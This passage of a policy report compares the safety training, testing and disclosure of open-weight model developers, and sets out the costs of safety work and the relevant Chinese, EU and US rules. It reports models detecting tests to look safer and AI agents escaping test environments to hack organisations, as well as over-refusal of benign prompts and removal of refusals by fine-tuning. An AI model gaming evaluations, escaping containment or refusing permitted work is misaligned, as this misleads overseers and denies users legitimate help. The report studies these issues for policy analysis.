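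The claim that DeepSeek ran undisclosed evaluations rests on one anonymous source. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, could not establish when DeepSeek ran the tests or what they covered, and the company didn't comment. They link the secrecy to Beijing's caution about information on AI risks. If the source is right, the "none" in DeepSeek's row of the first table reflects a decision not to publish. But "internal evaluations" could mean anything from a week of multiple-choice questions to something like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, and outsiders can't check whether the company acted on tests it didn't publish.

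### Why test results are weak evidence about effort

None of these tests measures how hard a developer worked on safety. The models range from 117 billion parameters (gpt-oss) to 2.8 trillion (K3), the prompts range from single requests to long Korean conversations, and the filters were sometimes on, sometimes off and sometimes on for only one side of a comparison. Wording alone can change a score substantially. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biological research prompts, R1 refused 0% of requests under one framing and 31% under another. Nearly all of FAR.AI's attacks succeeded against V4-Pro, yet it was the most resistant of four models, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the fixed set of adversarial prompts that Agarwal used. A high refusal rate may not reflect careful work either, since Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the benign prompts in *RefusalBench*'s standard version. Overall rankings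 are just as unreliable. In *DeepSight* (2026), which scores 14 models on nine frontier risks, Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first overall but last on manipulation, and the older GPT-4o beat GPT-5.2, perhaps because a less capable model can look safer. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* reported in June 2026 that models, including V4-Pro, have begun to detect when they are being tested, and a model that does so may behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

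### Which differences are in training, testing or disclosure

The evidence is rough, so only large differences that several testers found independently are worth much. One such difference is DeepSeek's weakness against jailbreaks, which appears in the company's own tests of R1, CAISI's tests of R1-0528 and FAR.AI's test of V4-Pro. These tests used different prompts and cover models released over more than a year. Agarwal's result for V4-Pro goes against the pattern, but it comes from a fixed set of prompts, and a determined attacker isn't limited to those. So there is a real difference in training, but it doesn't match the reports. Alibaba described the least safety training of the five developers, yet its models resist jailbreaks better than DeepSeek's. The Chinese developers differ much less on plain requests, because all their models refuse most openly harmful ones, whether or not they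 were trained to.

Microsoft is harder to place, because without figures or an outside test there's no telling how Phi-4-reasoning would compare with Qwen or R1.

The developers differ more in testing, and this difference does match their reports. Only OpenAI published an attempt to find out how dangerous its model could become in an attacker's hands. At least some of the other developers had models capable enough to need such a test. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored 50.5 on CVE-Bench and 40.0 on Cybench, two tests of hacking skill, while OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 42.2 and 49.5. On these tests, Moonshot's model was about as capable in cybersecurity as the one OpenAI retrained and tested before release. Z.ai had even less excuse in 2026, because CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity at its release.

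Government testers have since done some but not all of this work for the developers. CAISI didn't strip out GLM-5.2's refusals or retrain it to be more dangerous, so the model's scores are a lower bound on what an attacker could get from it. DeepSeek's unpublished tests might shrink the gap a little. A developer could also have retrained a model as OpenAI did without reporting it, though that would be expensive and earn no public credit.

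Other differences are probably only in disclosure, including Alibaba's refusal training, Moonshot's hosted filter, and the scores behind Microsoft's "minor regression". Selective reporting also occurs with capabilities. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro looked level with American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026), using its own benchmarks, rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

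Developers may also leave out of their safety reports training that has little to do with preventing harm. CAISI found that K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. Some of the difference could come from the Chinese text the model learned from, but Moonshot may also have trained for it. A reader of Moonshot's K2 safety section would not expect the difference.

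Embarrassment would explain why Microsoft withheld a poor result, but not why Alibaba didn't publish a flattering table of its own. Alibaba's model beat its open rivals in a competitor's test, and publishing a table would have taken little effort.

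## What does safety work cost in money, time and leaderboard position?

Developers may do little safety work because it takes computing time, data and labelling, and staff time, can delay the release, and sometimes lowers capability scores. DeepSeek has published enough about R1 to estimate what the computing time and the data and labelling cost, and both amounts are small compared with the cost of the model.

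### Computing and data

DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours for R1's reasoning training, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $294,000, made up of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating fine-tuning examples and $82,000 for R1 itself. Scientific American reported that the base model had already cost about $6 million.

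DeepSeek doesn't price its safety training separately, but a rough ceiling follows from these figures. If R1's final stage of reinforcement learning had used up the whole $82,000 and every step cost the same, the 400 of its 1,700 steps that used helpfulness and safety rewards cost, in dollars,

$$82{,}000 \times \frac{400}{1{,}700} \approx 19{,}300$$

or about 0.3% of the $6.3 million for the base model and the reasoning training together. Safety accounted for only part of even that. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 12,000 questions about harmlessness, compared with 66,000 about helpfulness and 80,000 on mathematics, code, science and logic.

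Fine-tuning is cheaper still. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Safety Tax*) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model five times over on 1,000 safety examples. This took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 chips, which is at most two chip-hours, or $4 at DeepSeek's price. A team at the telecoms company China Unicom used about 50,000 examples to make R1 safer (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*). At Huang and colleagues' rate, training on that many examples would cost about $200 for a 32-billion-parameter model and more for the full R1.

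Reinforcement learning on the full R1 is one of the more expensive forms of safety training. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 steps of it on 1,024 Huawei Ascend chips, but they don't report how long this took. DeepSeek's training steps for R1-Zero took 69 seconds on average. At that pace, 500 steps would take just under ten hours and cost about $19,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If each step took five times as long, the cost would be just under $100,000, still less than 2% of what R1 and its base model cost.

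Labelling could cost as much as the computing. DeepSeek doesn't say who labelled the 106,000 answers for its safety reward model or what the work cost. If people labelled them all at two minutes each, the work took about 3,500 hours, or $71,000 at $20 an hour. A developer can avoid most of this cost by using a model as the judge. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers during training, and it agreed with human judges on 90% to 94% of them. When they used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, instead, a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation went from handling 53% of harmful requests safely to 97.5%, compared with 98.7% when GPT-4o was the judge. Huang and colleagues also put both of their safety training sets online for free.

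DeepSeek's total excludes salaries and its trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model. None of these sums covers red-teaming by experts or frontier-risk evaluation of the kind OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Most of the cost of that work is skilled people's time, and a company can't hire biosecurity experts by the hour as easily as it can rent chips.

An ordinary content-safety test costs much less, and any company that can train a trillion-parameter model can pay for one. Moonshot's test design for Kimi K2 produces about 5,600 answers across four models. If each answer takes two minutes to mark, one person could mark them all in 190 hours, or about five weeks, and a few people could do it in one or two.

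### How much capability does safety training cost?

The safety tax is the loss in capability scores that safety training causes, if any. Sun and colleagues define it as

$$T = \max(0,\; J_{\text{before}} - J_{\text{after}})$$

where J is the model's average score on reasoning problems, so a model that improves pays no tax. Researchers disagree about whether a tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) builds inevitability into its definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall.

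Huang and colleagues found that safety training can sharply reduce a model's reasoning scores. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built on a Qwen chat model, on one of two sets of 1,000 examples. In DirectRefusal, every harmful question gets the same one-line chain of reasoning ("I should not answer this question!") and then a refusal. In SafeChain, each refusal follows long and varied reasoning. Training on DirectRefusal cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but the model's average on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5. The original chat model scored 40.8, so the safety training erased the entire gain from reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered the average by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

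In the same month, March 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that safety training caused almost no loss in reasoning performance. They fine-tuned R1 and its six distillations on a mixture of safety examples and worked reasoning. The largest loss was 3.1 points on MATH-500, a mathematics test, and 1.8 points on GPQA, where one model gained 5 points. All seven models did worse on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, by between 0.3 and 4.1 points. Losses in all seven are unlikely to be chance, so the training probably did make the models slightly worse at coding.

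The safety gains were also smaller than in Huang and colleagues' experiment, partly because these models started with a lower rate of harm on the test Zhang and colleagues used. On average, refusals of risky questions rose from 60.5% to 68.9%, and harmful replies fell from 2.8% to 1.3%. The test is in Chinese and covers Chinese political concerns along with discrimination and violence, so a model could improve a good deal on it and still help someone write malware. The full R1's largest gain in recognising risky content was on incitement to separatism.

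### Newer methods

Several papers from 2026 report strong safety gains with little loss of capability. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) scores a model's reasoning and its answer separately during training. Unsafe answers fell from 53.4% to 1.0%, and the paper reports that general reasoning held up.

Sun and colleagues tried to remove the tax by design. At each training step, they compute one direction of change that would make the model safer and another that would make it better at reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

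$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Here g<sub>s</sub> is the safety direction and g<sub>r</sub> is the reasoning direction. If the reasoning direction is (1, 0) and the safety direction is (−0.6, 0.8), their dot product is −0.6, so they conflict, and the corrected safety direction is (0, 0.8). The model still becomes safer, but more slowly, and the safety change no longer worsens its reasoning. This protection is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only the kinds of problem the developer uses to compute the reasoning direction.

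The method worked well on small models. Averaged over five capability tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation gained 1.5 points, the 7-billion one lost 0.7, and the 14-billion one gained 0.5. All three changes are probably noise, because one of the tests has only 30 questions. The correction seems to help a little, since the 7-billion model was slightly worse at mathematics and coding without it.

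The abstract of *SAVeR²* overstates the result in describing the safety tax as effectively eliminated. The full R1's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. This is the only capability result that Sun and colleagues give at that size, but MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a drop of 1.3 points is probably real. Two of the three smaller models also scored lower on MMLU. The 7-billion version with the best safety scores became less useful too, refusing 48% of harmless test requests, up from 5% before training.

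### Why the experiments disagree

The type of safety data seems to matter most. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models lose ability when they learn to imitate text unlike their own. To test this, they had s1.1-7B rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on the results. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the model's average on four reasoning tests from 57.8 to 18.5. Training on the rewritten ones lowered it only to 48.7, and the model still handled 96% of harmful requests safely. Both sets had the same questions, and every answer was meant to be a refusal, so the way the examples were written accounts for about 30 points of the loss.

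Huang and colleagues had already found weak evidence of this. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek R1 distillation. When Huang's team trained another R1 distillation on SafeChain, it lost only 1 point on GPQA, while s1.1-32B lost 7. But the R1 distillation's harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points and didn't become safer.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) extends the idea by correcting the model on text it writes during training. Across five models, this improved safety by an average of 4 points and reasoning by 3 compared with ThinkSafe, an earlier method that has the model imitate complete examples.

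The results in the table vary widely. Each row uses a different set of capability tests, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Starting model | Safety training | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 |
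| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten by the model | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples | 57.8 | 40.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1 distillation, 7B | STAR-1 | 65.5 | 61.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1 distillation, 7B | Their own method | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1, 671B | Their own method | 86.6 (MMLU only) | 85.3 (MMLU only) |

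Training on STAR-1 lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's score by 17 points and another's by only 4, so the starting model and the choice of tests matter too. Model size matters less than one might expect. Training on DirectRefusal badly hurt performance at both 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest model that Sun and colleagues trained did no better than the smallest.

The effect of the training method is harder to separate from the effect of the data. Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both found little loss of reasoning ability, but they mixed reasoning problems into the safety training. The experiments with the largest losses used only safety examples. Huang and colleagues point out that they used only fine-tuning, so their result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for R1's safety training.

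The worst losses therefore come from conditions that a large developer can easily avoid. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have their own reasoning problems to mix with safety examples, can generate those examples with the model they are training, and already run reinforcement learning. A loss of zero to three points is a reasonable guess for them, but only a guess, because none of them has published a full set of scores for its main model before and after safety training. The closest figure is DeepSeek's estimate that R1 lost more than six points on Chinese SimpleQA by declining to answer.

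Training a model to refuse openly harmful requests may take hardly any data. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to bring out refusals in s1.1-7B, and suggest that the model could already recognize harmful requests. This would help explain why nearly all the Chinese models refuse openly criminal requests but differ so much under jailbreaks.

### What leaderboards reward

A loss of one or two points matters more on a leaderboard than to a user. Sun and colleagues compared R1 with four other models on MMLU, where it came second, behind Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. Their safety-trained version of R1 would come third, a tenth of a point behind Claude 4 Sonnet. The same training moved R1 from last place to second on their test of harmful requests, but a company's advertised MMLU score would reflect only the drop.

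The developers mostly use their reports to advertise capability. Alibaba's main results table for its largest Qwen3 model has 23 rows and DeepSeek's main comparison for R1 has 21, but none of them covers safety. DeepSeek and Moonshot put their safety results in tables separate from their main results.

Developers also cite their place on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. DeepSeek cites R1's tie for first place in January 2025, in a version of the ranking that adjusts for style. Moonshot cites Kimi K2's position as the top open model in July 2025. In November 2026, an IT之家 headline reported K3.1 Pro's first place among open models on Agent Arena. A ranking by votes has no separate safety score, so safety affects it only through what voters happen to ask, and a voter whose request was just refused will probably choose the other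 model. Separate safety rankings exist, such as the one in *DeepSight*, but they don't affect a model's place on Arena.

R1 also attracted many users before DeepSeek published its safety tests in September 2025. By then, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model there, according to Scientific American.

Developers accept lower scores when they expect users to notice the benefit, as DeepSeek did to keep R1's reasoning in one language. DeepSeek also used a helpfulness reward for R1 despite a similar risk. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. Developers may therefore accept a small loss of capability if the training brings something they value more, but most users don't benefit from refusals.

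### Release speed

Time for safety work may be scarcer than money. Moonshot released six Kimi models between July 2025 and November 2026 (K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro), about one every three months. DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash five weeks after releasing it. Two rival models came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss.

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. If a leading open model stays in front for about that long, a two-week delay for safety testing shortens its lead by 14%. The same delay would shorten a year-long lead by 4%. Rivals' releases could make the lead even shorter, and each week of testing would then take up a larger share of it.

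Testing doesn't have to delay the launch. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after it started selling access to the model, and it could use a gap like that to test a model while customers are already paying for it. UK AISI and CAISI had their first results on K3 within a week. They already had the tests and staff, which most developers don't, but a developer would have to set this up only once. The main difficulty comes if the tests go badly, because by then the company has promised to release the weights on a particular date.

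Pressure to release quickly explains the missing frontier-risk evaluations better than money does. Those evaluations need a nearly finished model, specialists who are hard to hire, and time just when everyone wants to ship. Time pressure explains light safety training less well, because a developer can prepare the data months ahead and the final run takes hours or days. DeepSeek's whole R1 phase, including the safety reward, took about 80 hours on 512 chips.

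Release speed also doesn't predict which developers publish the most about safety. Moonshot depends on Kimi and releases new versions often, yet it published far more safety results for K2 than Microsoft did for Phi-4-reasoning. Microsoft doesn't depend on Phi for its income and was under much less pressure to hurry.

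## Who is legally answerable once the weights are public?

Safety training is cheap for a large developer, but few users reward it, so a legal duty might influence developers more than the cost does. China, the European Union, California and New York all have rules for AI developers. China's rules apply mainly to services offered to the public. The EU's rules also apply to downloadable weights, but the duties most closely related to safety work do not apply to most open models. California's rules cover only models far larger than the ones the Chinese developers released in 2025.

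### China regulates the service

China's main rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other regulators issued in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws, has a translation of the full text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies and research bodies that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Under Article 22, an API, which lets other companies' software send questions to a model, also counts as a service.

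The Measures don't mention publishing weights. A company that only published weights would probably fall outside them, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all run chatbots in China and have to comply for those. If another Chinese company builds a public app on R1, that company is the provider and is legally responsible for the app's output.

Article 9 makes a provider responsible as the producer of generated content. Article 4 bans, among other things, incitement to subversion or separatism, support for terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report the matter to the authorities.

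That duty to correct the model is the closest the Measures come to requiring safety training, and it applies only after something has gone wrong. Providers must also take steps to prevent discrimination when they choose training data and build the model. Complying with either duty can change the weights, but a developer has these duties only if it runs a service.

Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any popular chatbot. The test standard for this assessment began as a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024 and became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the following year. The 2024 version lists 31 risks and requires the provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse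 at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

These numerical tests cover content safety but don't measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon. Under the 2024 document, providers should also keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords. DeepSeek's hosted filter begins with a keyword check of this kind.

Regulators can warn a provider, order corrections and suspend the service, and other Chinese laws add penalties. Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration have other agencies take "technical measures" against a foreign service, which in practice means blocking it. Blocking a website doesn't affect weights that people in China have already downloaded.

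### Do these rules explain strong filters and weak weights?

Chinese law is a good explanation for the filters. On DeepSeek's own 1,120 questions, R1 alone avoided unsafe answers 74.8% of the time, compared with 91.5% with its filter. If R1 scored the same on the official test, it would fail the 90% requirement without the filter and narrowly pass with it. DeepSeek's questions are not the official ones, and half of them are in English, so these results only illustrate how a developer could pass a test of its service without changing the weights.

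The law is a weaker explanation for light safety training. Alibaba has to follow the same Measures as DeepSeek, yet its models resist jailbreaks much better. Moonshot trained K2 against machine-generated jailbreaks, although a filter might have satisfied the regulator. The Measures let developers choose where to put their safety work, and the three companies made different choices.

DeepSeek may also have trained some legal compliance into R1's weights. If the Chinese quiz questions that R1 declined to answer were political, people who downloaded R1 outside China got a model with refusals that suited Chinese content rules and weak protection against jailbreaks.

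The law also doesn't explain why some filters block so many harmless prompts. In Agarwal's audit, Moonshot's service refused or returned nothing for 70% of harmless prompts, far above the 5% limit in the 2024 standard. Agarwal's prompts differed from the kind the standard is meant for, but a company aiming only to pass the official test would have no reason to block so much.

### China's voluntary rules

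Chinese authorities have addressed open weights more directly in documents that are not legally binding and carry no penalties. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 came out in September 2025, two days before *Nature* published the R1 paper. It warns that flaws in an open model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can use open models to build harmful models.

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. The commitments included red-teaming their models. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had privately tested for frontier risks, which is consistent with that promise. But nobody can fine a signatory for testing badly or withholding the results.

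China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains an article on AI. The article mostly describes what the state will do, such as supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring, and it does not require developers to run any test before releasing weights.

China may adopt more specific rules for open models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the country's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release these models and how others reuse them. The planning ministry has linked sharing open models to compliance systems, while Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without attaching conditions. Beijing has a reason to keep releases easy, because open models have spread Chinese technology abroad without export licences.

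### The EU's AI Act covers the weights

The EU's AI Act applies to the model itself as well as to services built on it. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act (2025) treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the EU market, even if the download is free. The developer has the legal duties of a "provider", even if it is based outside the EU, and those duties don't pass to the repository.

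The duties depend on the licence and on whether the model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers associated with the most advanced models. The table below draws on the guidelines and the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Free and open licence, no systemic risk | Restricted licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the EU's AI Office | No | Yes | Yes |
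| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft | No | No | Yes |

Only the last row requires safety work. The first two require records of it, but the AI Office sees the technical documentation only on request, and the public may never see it.

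The exemption for open models therefore removes the duty closest to safety reporting. The Commission, following the Act, reasons that developers are already transparent if they publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use. This argument is weak for safety, because R1's weights were public for eight months before DeepSeek published any safety tests, and Qwen3's weights don't show how Alibaba trained it to refuse. The Commission does make open developers publish a training-data summary, because the weights don't show what the model learned from, and it could have applied the same reasoning to test results.

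Anyone can test an open model, and outsiders ran content-safety tests on most of these models. The developer's own results therefore matter less for content safety, which could justify the exemption. That argument is weaker for frontier-risk evaluations, for which OpenAI needed specialist data, retrained models and outside biologists.

### How large a model has to be

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A common estimate for a language model is

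$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. The "A22B" in Qwen3-235B-A22B means that the model uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time. With 36 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

$$6 \times (22 \times 10^{9}) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{24}$$

which is about half the threshold. The same formula gives roughly 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for R1's base model and 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Kimi K2. Later training adds to these totals, but for R1 it added only about 5%. All three models were therefore probably below the line, although they were among the best open models of their time.

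Newer models may be above the threshold. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would cross it by using about 56 billion parameters per token, only 2% of the 2.8 trillion parameters in Moonshot's K3.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model is over the threshold can argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to qualify, but it still has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

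The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That extension covers R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Phi-4-reasoning. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the duties began, though the company's own framework already called for thorough tests.

### Who answers for a modified copy

A person who retrains an open model seldom becomes its provider under the Act. The Commission's rough test is whether the retraining used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Even a company that repeated all of R1's reasoning training on DeepSeek's base model would reach only about 5%. Under the guidelines, significant changes in the model's abilities or risks also matter, so the Commission could treat an extreme case differently.

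For most modified models, the original developer's risk assessment is the only one the Act requires, if it requires any. If the model has systemic risk, the developer has good reason to examine what happens when someone removes its refusals. The developer could use OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning method for this, although the guidelines don't name it.

Developers can also avoid being the provider by making a model available outside the EU and clearly excluding the EU market. The guidelines then treat any company that later builds the model into a product for Europe as the provider. That company would have to answer the AI Office's questions about how the developer trained the model, even if it knew nothing about the training.

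### What the Commission has done so far

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its voluntary Code of Practice. The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Microsoft and OpenAI but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. TechInformed reported early on that no Chinese company had signed. Among American companies, Meta refused the whole code and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

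Declining to sign the code doesn't remove any duty. The Commission expects companies that haven't signed to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access. A developer of an exempt open model has little to explain, so it gains little by signing.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safety measures, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies only to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

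The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security and independent testing. The other, on copyright, went to companies that hadn't published a training-data summary or joined informal talks with the office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about ten companies received the safety requests and about twenty the copyright requests, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported. Mondaq's figure for the copyright set is more than thirty, which may be the total for both sets.

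Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that several Chinese companies were among those that received requests, but she didn't name them (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). A Chinese open-weight developer could have received either kind of request, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover the training-data summary.

The Commission's most advanced cases concern closed models. In December 2026 it was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies it had received on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). It had not fined either company, and it had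 not announced any penalty or formal case against a developer for releasing open weights.

The EU has started to test such models, though. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes evaluations of Chinese open-weight models by the EU's Joint Research Centre and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The research centre runs the models on its own secure computers and hasn't negotiated special access with the developers. A Commission spokesman described the work as a scientific comparison that also includes American and European models, so it isn't an enforcement step. Still, open weights make the regulator's work easier, because it can examine them without the developer granting access, as the developer of a closed model would have to.

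Companies that build on a model can also complain about its developer through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). This channel is of limited use for exempt open models. A European company that finds R1 badly documented, for example, can't complain that DeepSeek broke its documentation duty, because DeepSeek is exempt from that duty.

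### Reaching a developer outside the EU

Collecting a fine from a Chinese company would be hard if it had no office, assets or customers in Europe. The exemption for open models makes this harder because it also removes the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. Alibaba is easier to penalize than DeepSeek or Moonshot because it sells cloud computing in Europe and could lose that business.

An order to withdraw an open model could lead the developer and the repositories to delete their copies, but it wouldn't remove the copies on private computers.

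Europe's newest ban applies to products people use. From 2 December 2026, it is illegal to sell or use AI systems in the EU if they create sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on models. On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used a separate law on online platforms to question Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services. Where a developer is hard to reach, regulators may find it more practical to pursue the companies that distribute or host its model.

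### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It is a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against enabling disasters, including through copies that other people had modified. It would have come closer than SB 53 to making developers answerable for what others do with their weights.

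SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. The most advanced developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Large developers must also publish a safety framework, update it every year, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to another law firm, ZwillGen (2025). If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the approach "very light-touch".

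The law doesn't set a minimum amount of safety training or a score that a model must reach. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so a false promise could be a violation, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

The act has no general exemption for open weights, because it counts making a model available for others to use, copy or modify as deploying it. But most open models are too small to be covered. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the estimate above, Qwen3 used about a twentieth of that amount. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would need to use more than 550 billion parameters per token to count as a frontier model. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

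These thresholds, which are based on computing power, may miss DeepSeek and Moonshot, which can build some of the world's strongest open models with far less of it than the largest American companies use. California's lawmakers reasonably wanted to spare small companies and researchers, but computing power is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability as training becomes more efficient.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. That is a small sum for Alibaba or OpenAI, though the publicity might hurt more. The law doesn't exempt foreign companies, but to penalise one the attorney general would have to win in court and then collect the money, possibly from a company whose assets are all in China.

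New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also centres on published safety plans and incident reports, and large developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it targets the largest developers, so it may make American companies document more without much affecting the developers that document least.

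American politicians have also discussed banning or restricting Chinese models, according to Homeland Security News Wire. A ban would affect American users and hosts as well as the developers. Depending on how Congress wrote it, the ban could treat a Qwen model with careful safety training no better than R1.

### What the licences disclaim

A developer's licence sets out what users may do with the weights and is meant to limit what they can claim from the developer. DeepSeek released R1 and Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning under the MIT licence, while Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss use Apache 2.0. Both licences were written for ordinary software long before anyone released a reasoning model.

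The MIT licence lets people use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. It provides the work "as is", without warranty, and excludes the copyright holder's liability for claims or damages. Apache 2.0 does much the same in more detail. It excludes liability for negligence except where the law forbids this, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. It also lets companies that redistribute the work offer their customers a warranty, but only at their own risk.

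Suppose a bank builds an assistant on R1, an outsider tricks the assistant with hidden instructions, and the bank loses money. The bank would struggle to recover anything from DeepSeek because it accepted the licence. If a criminal instead uses R1 to write malware and attacks a hospital with it, the licence doesn't prevent the hospital from suing DeepSeek, because the hospital never accepted it. But the hospital would still need a legal theory that makes DeepSeek responsible for the criminal's act.

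Neither licence requires a host to add a filter or keep the model's refusals, so a company that hosts R1 can ignore DeepSeek's advice to filter it.

### What Moonshot changed for K3

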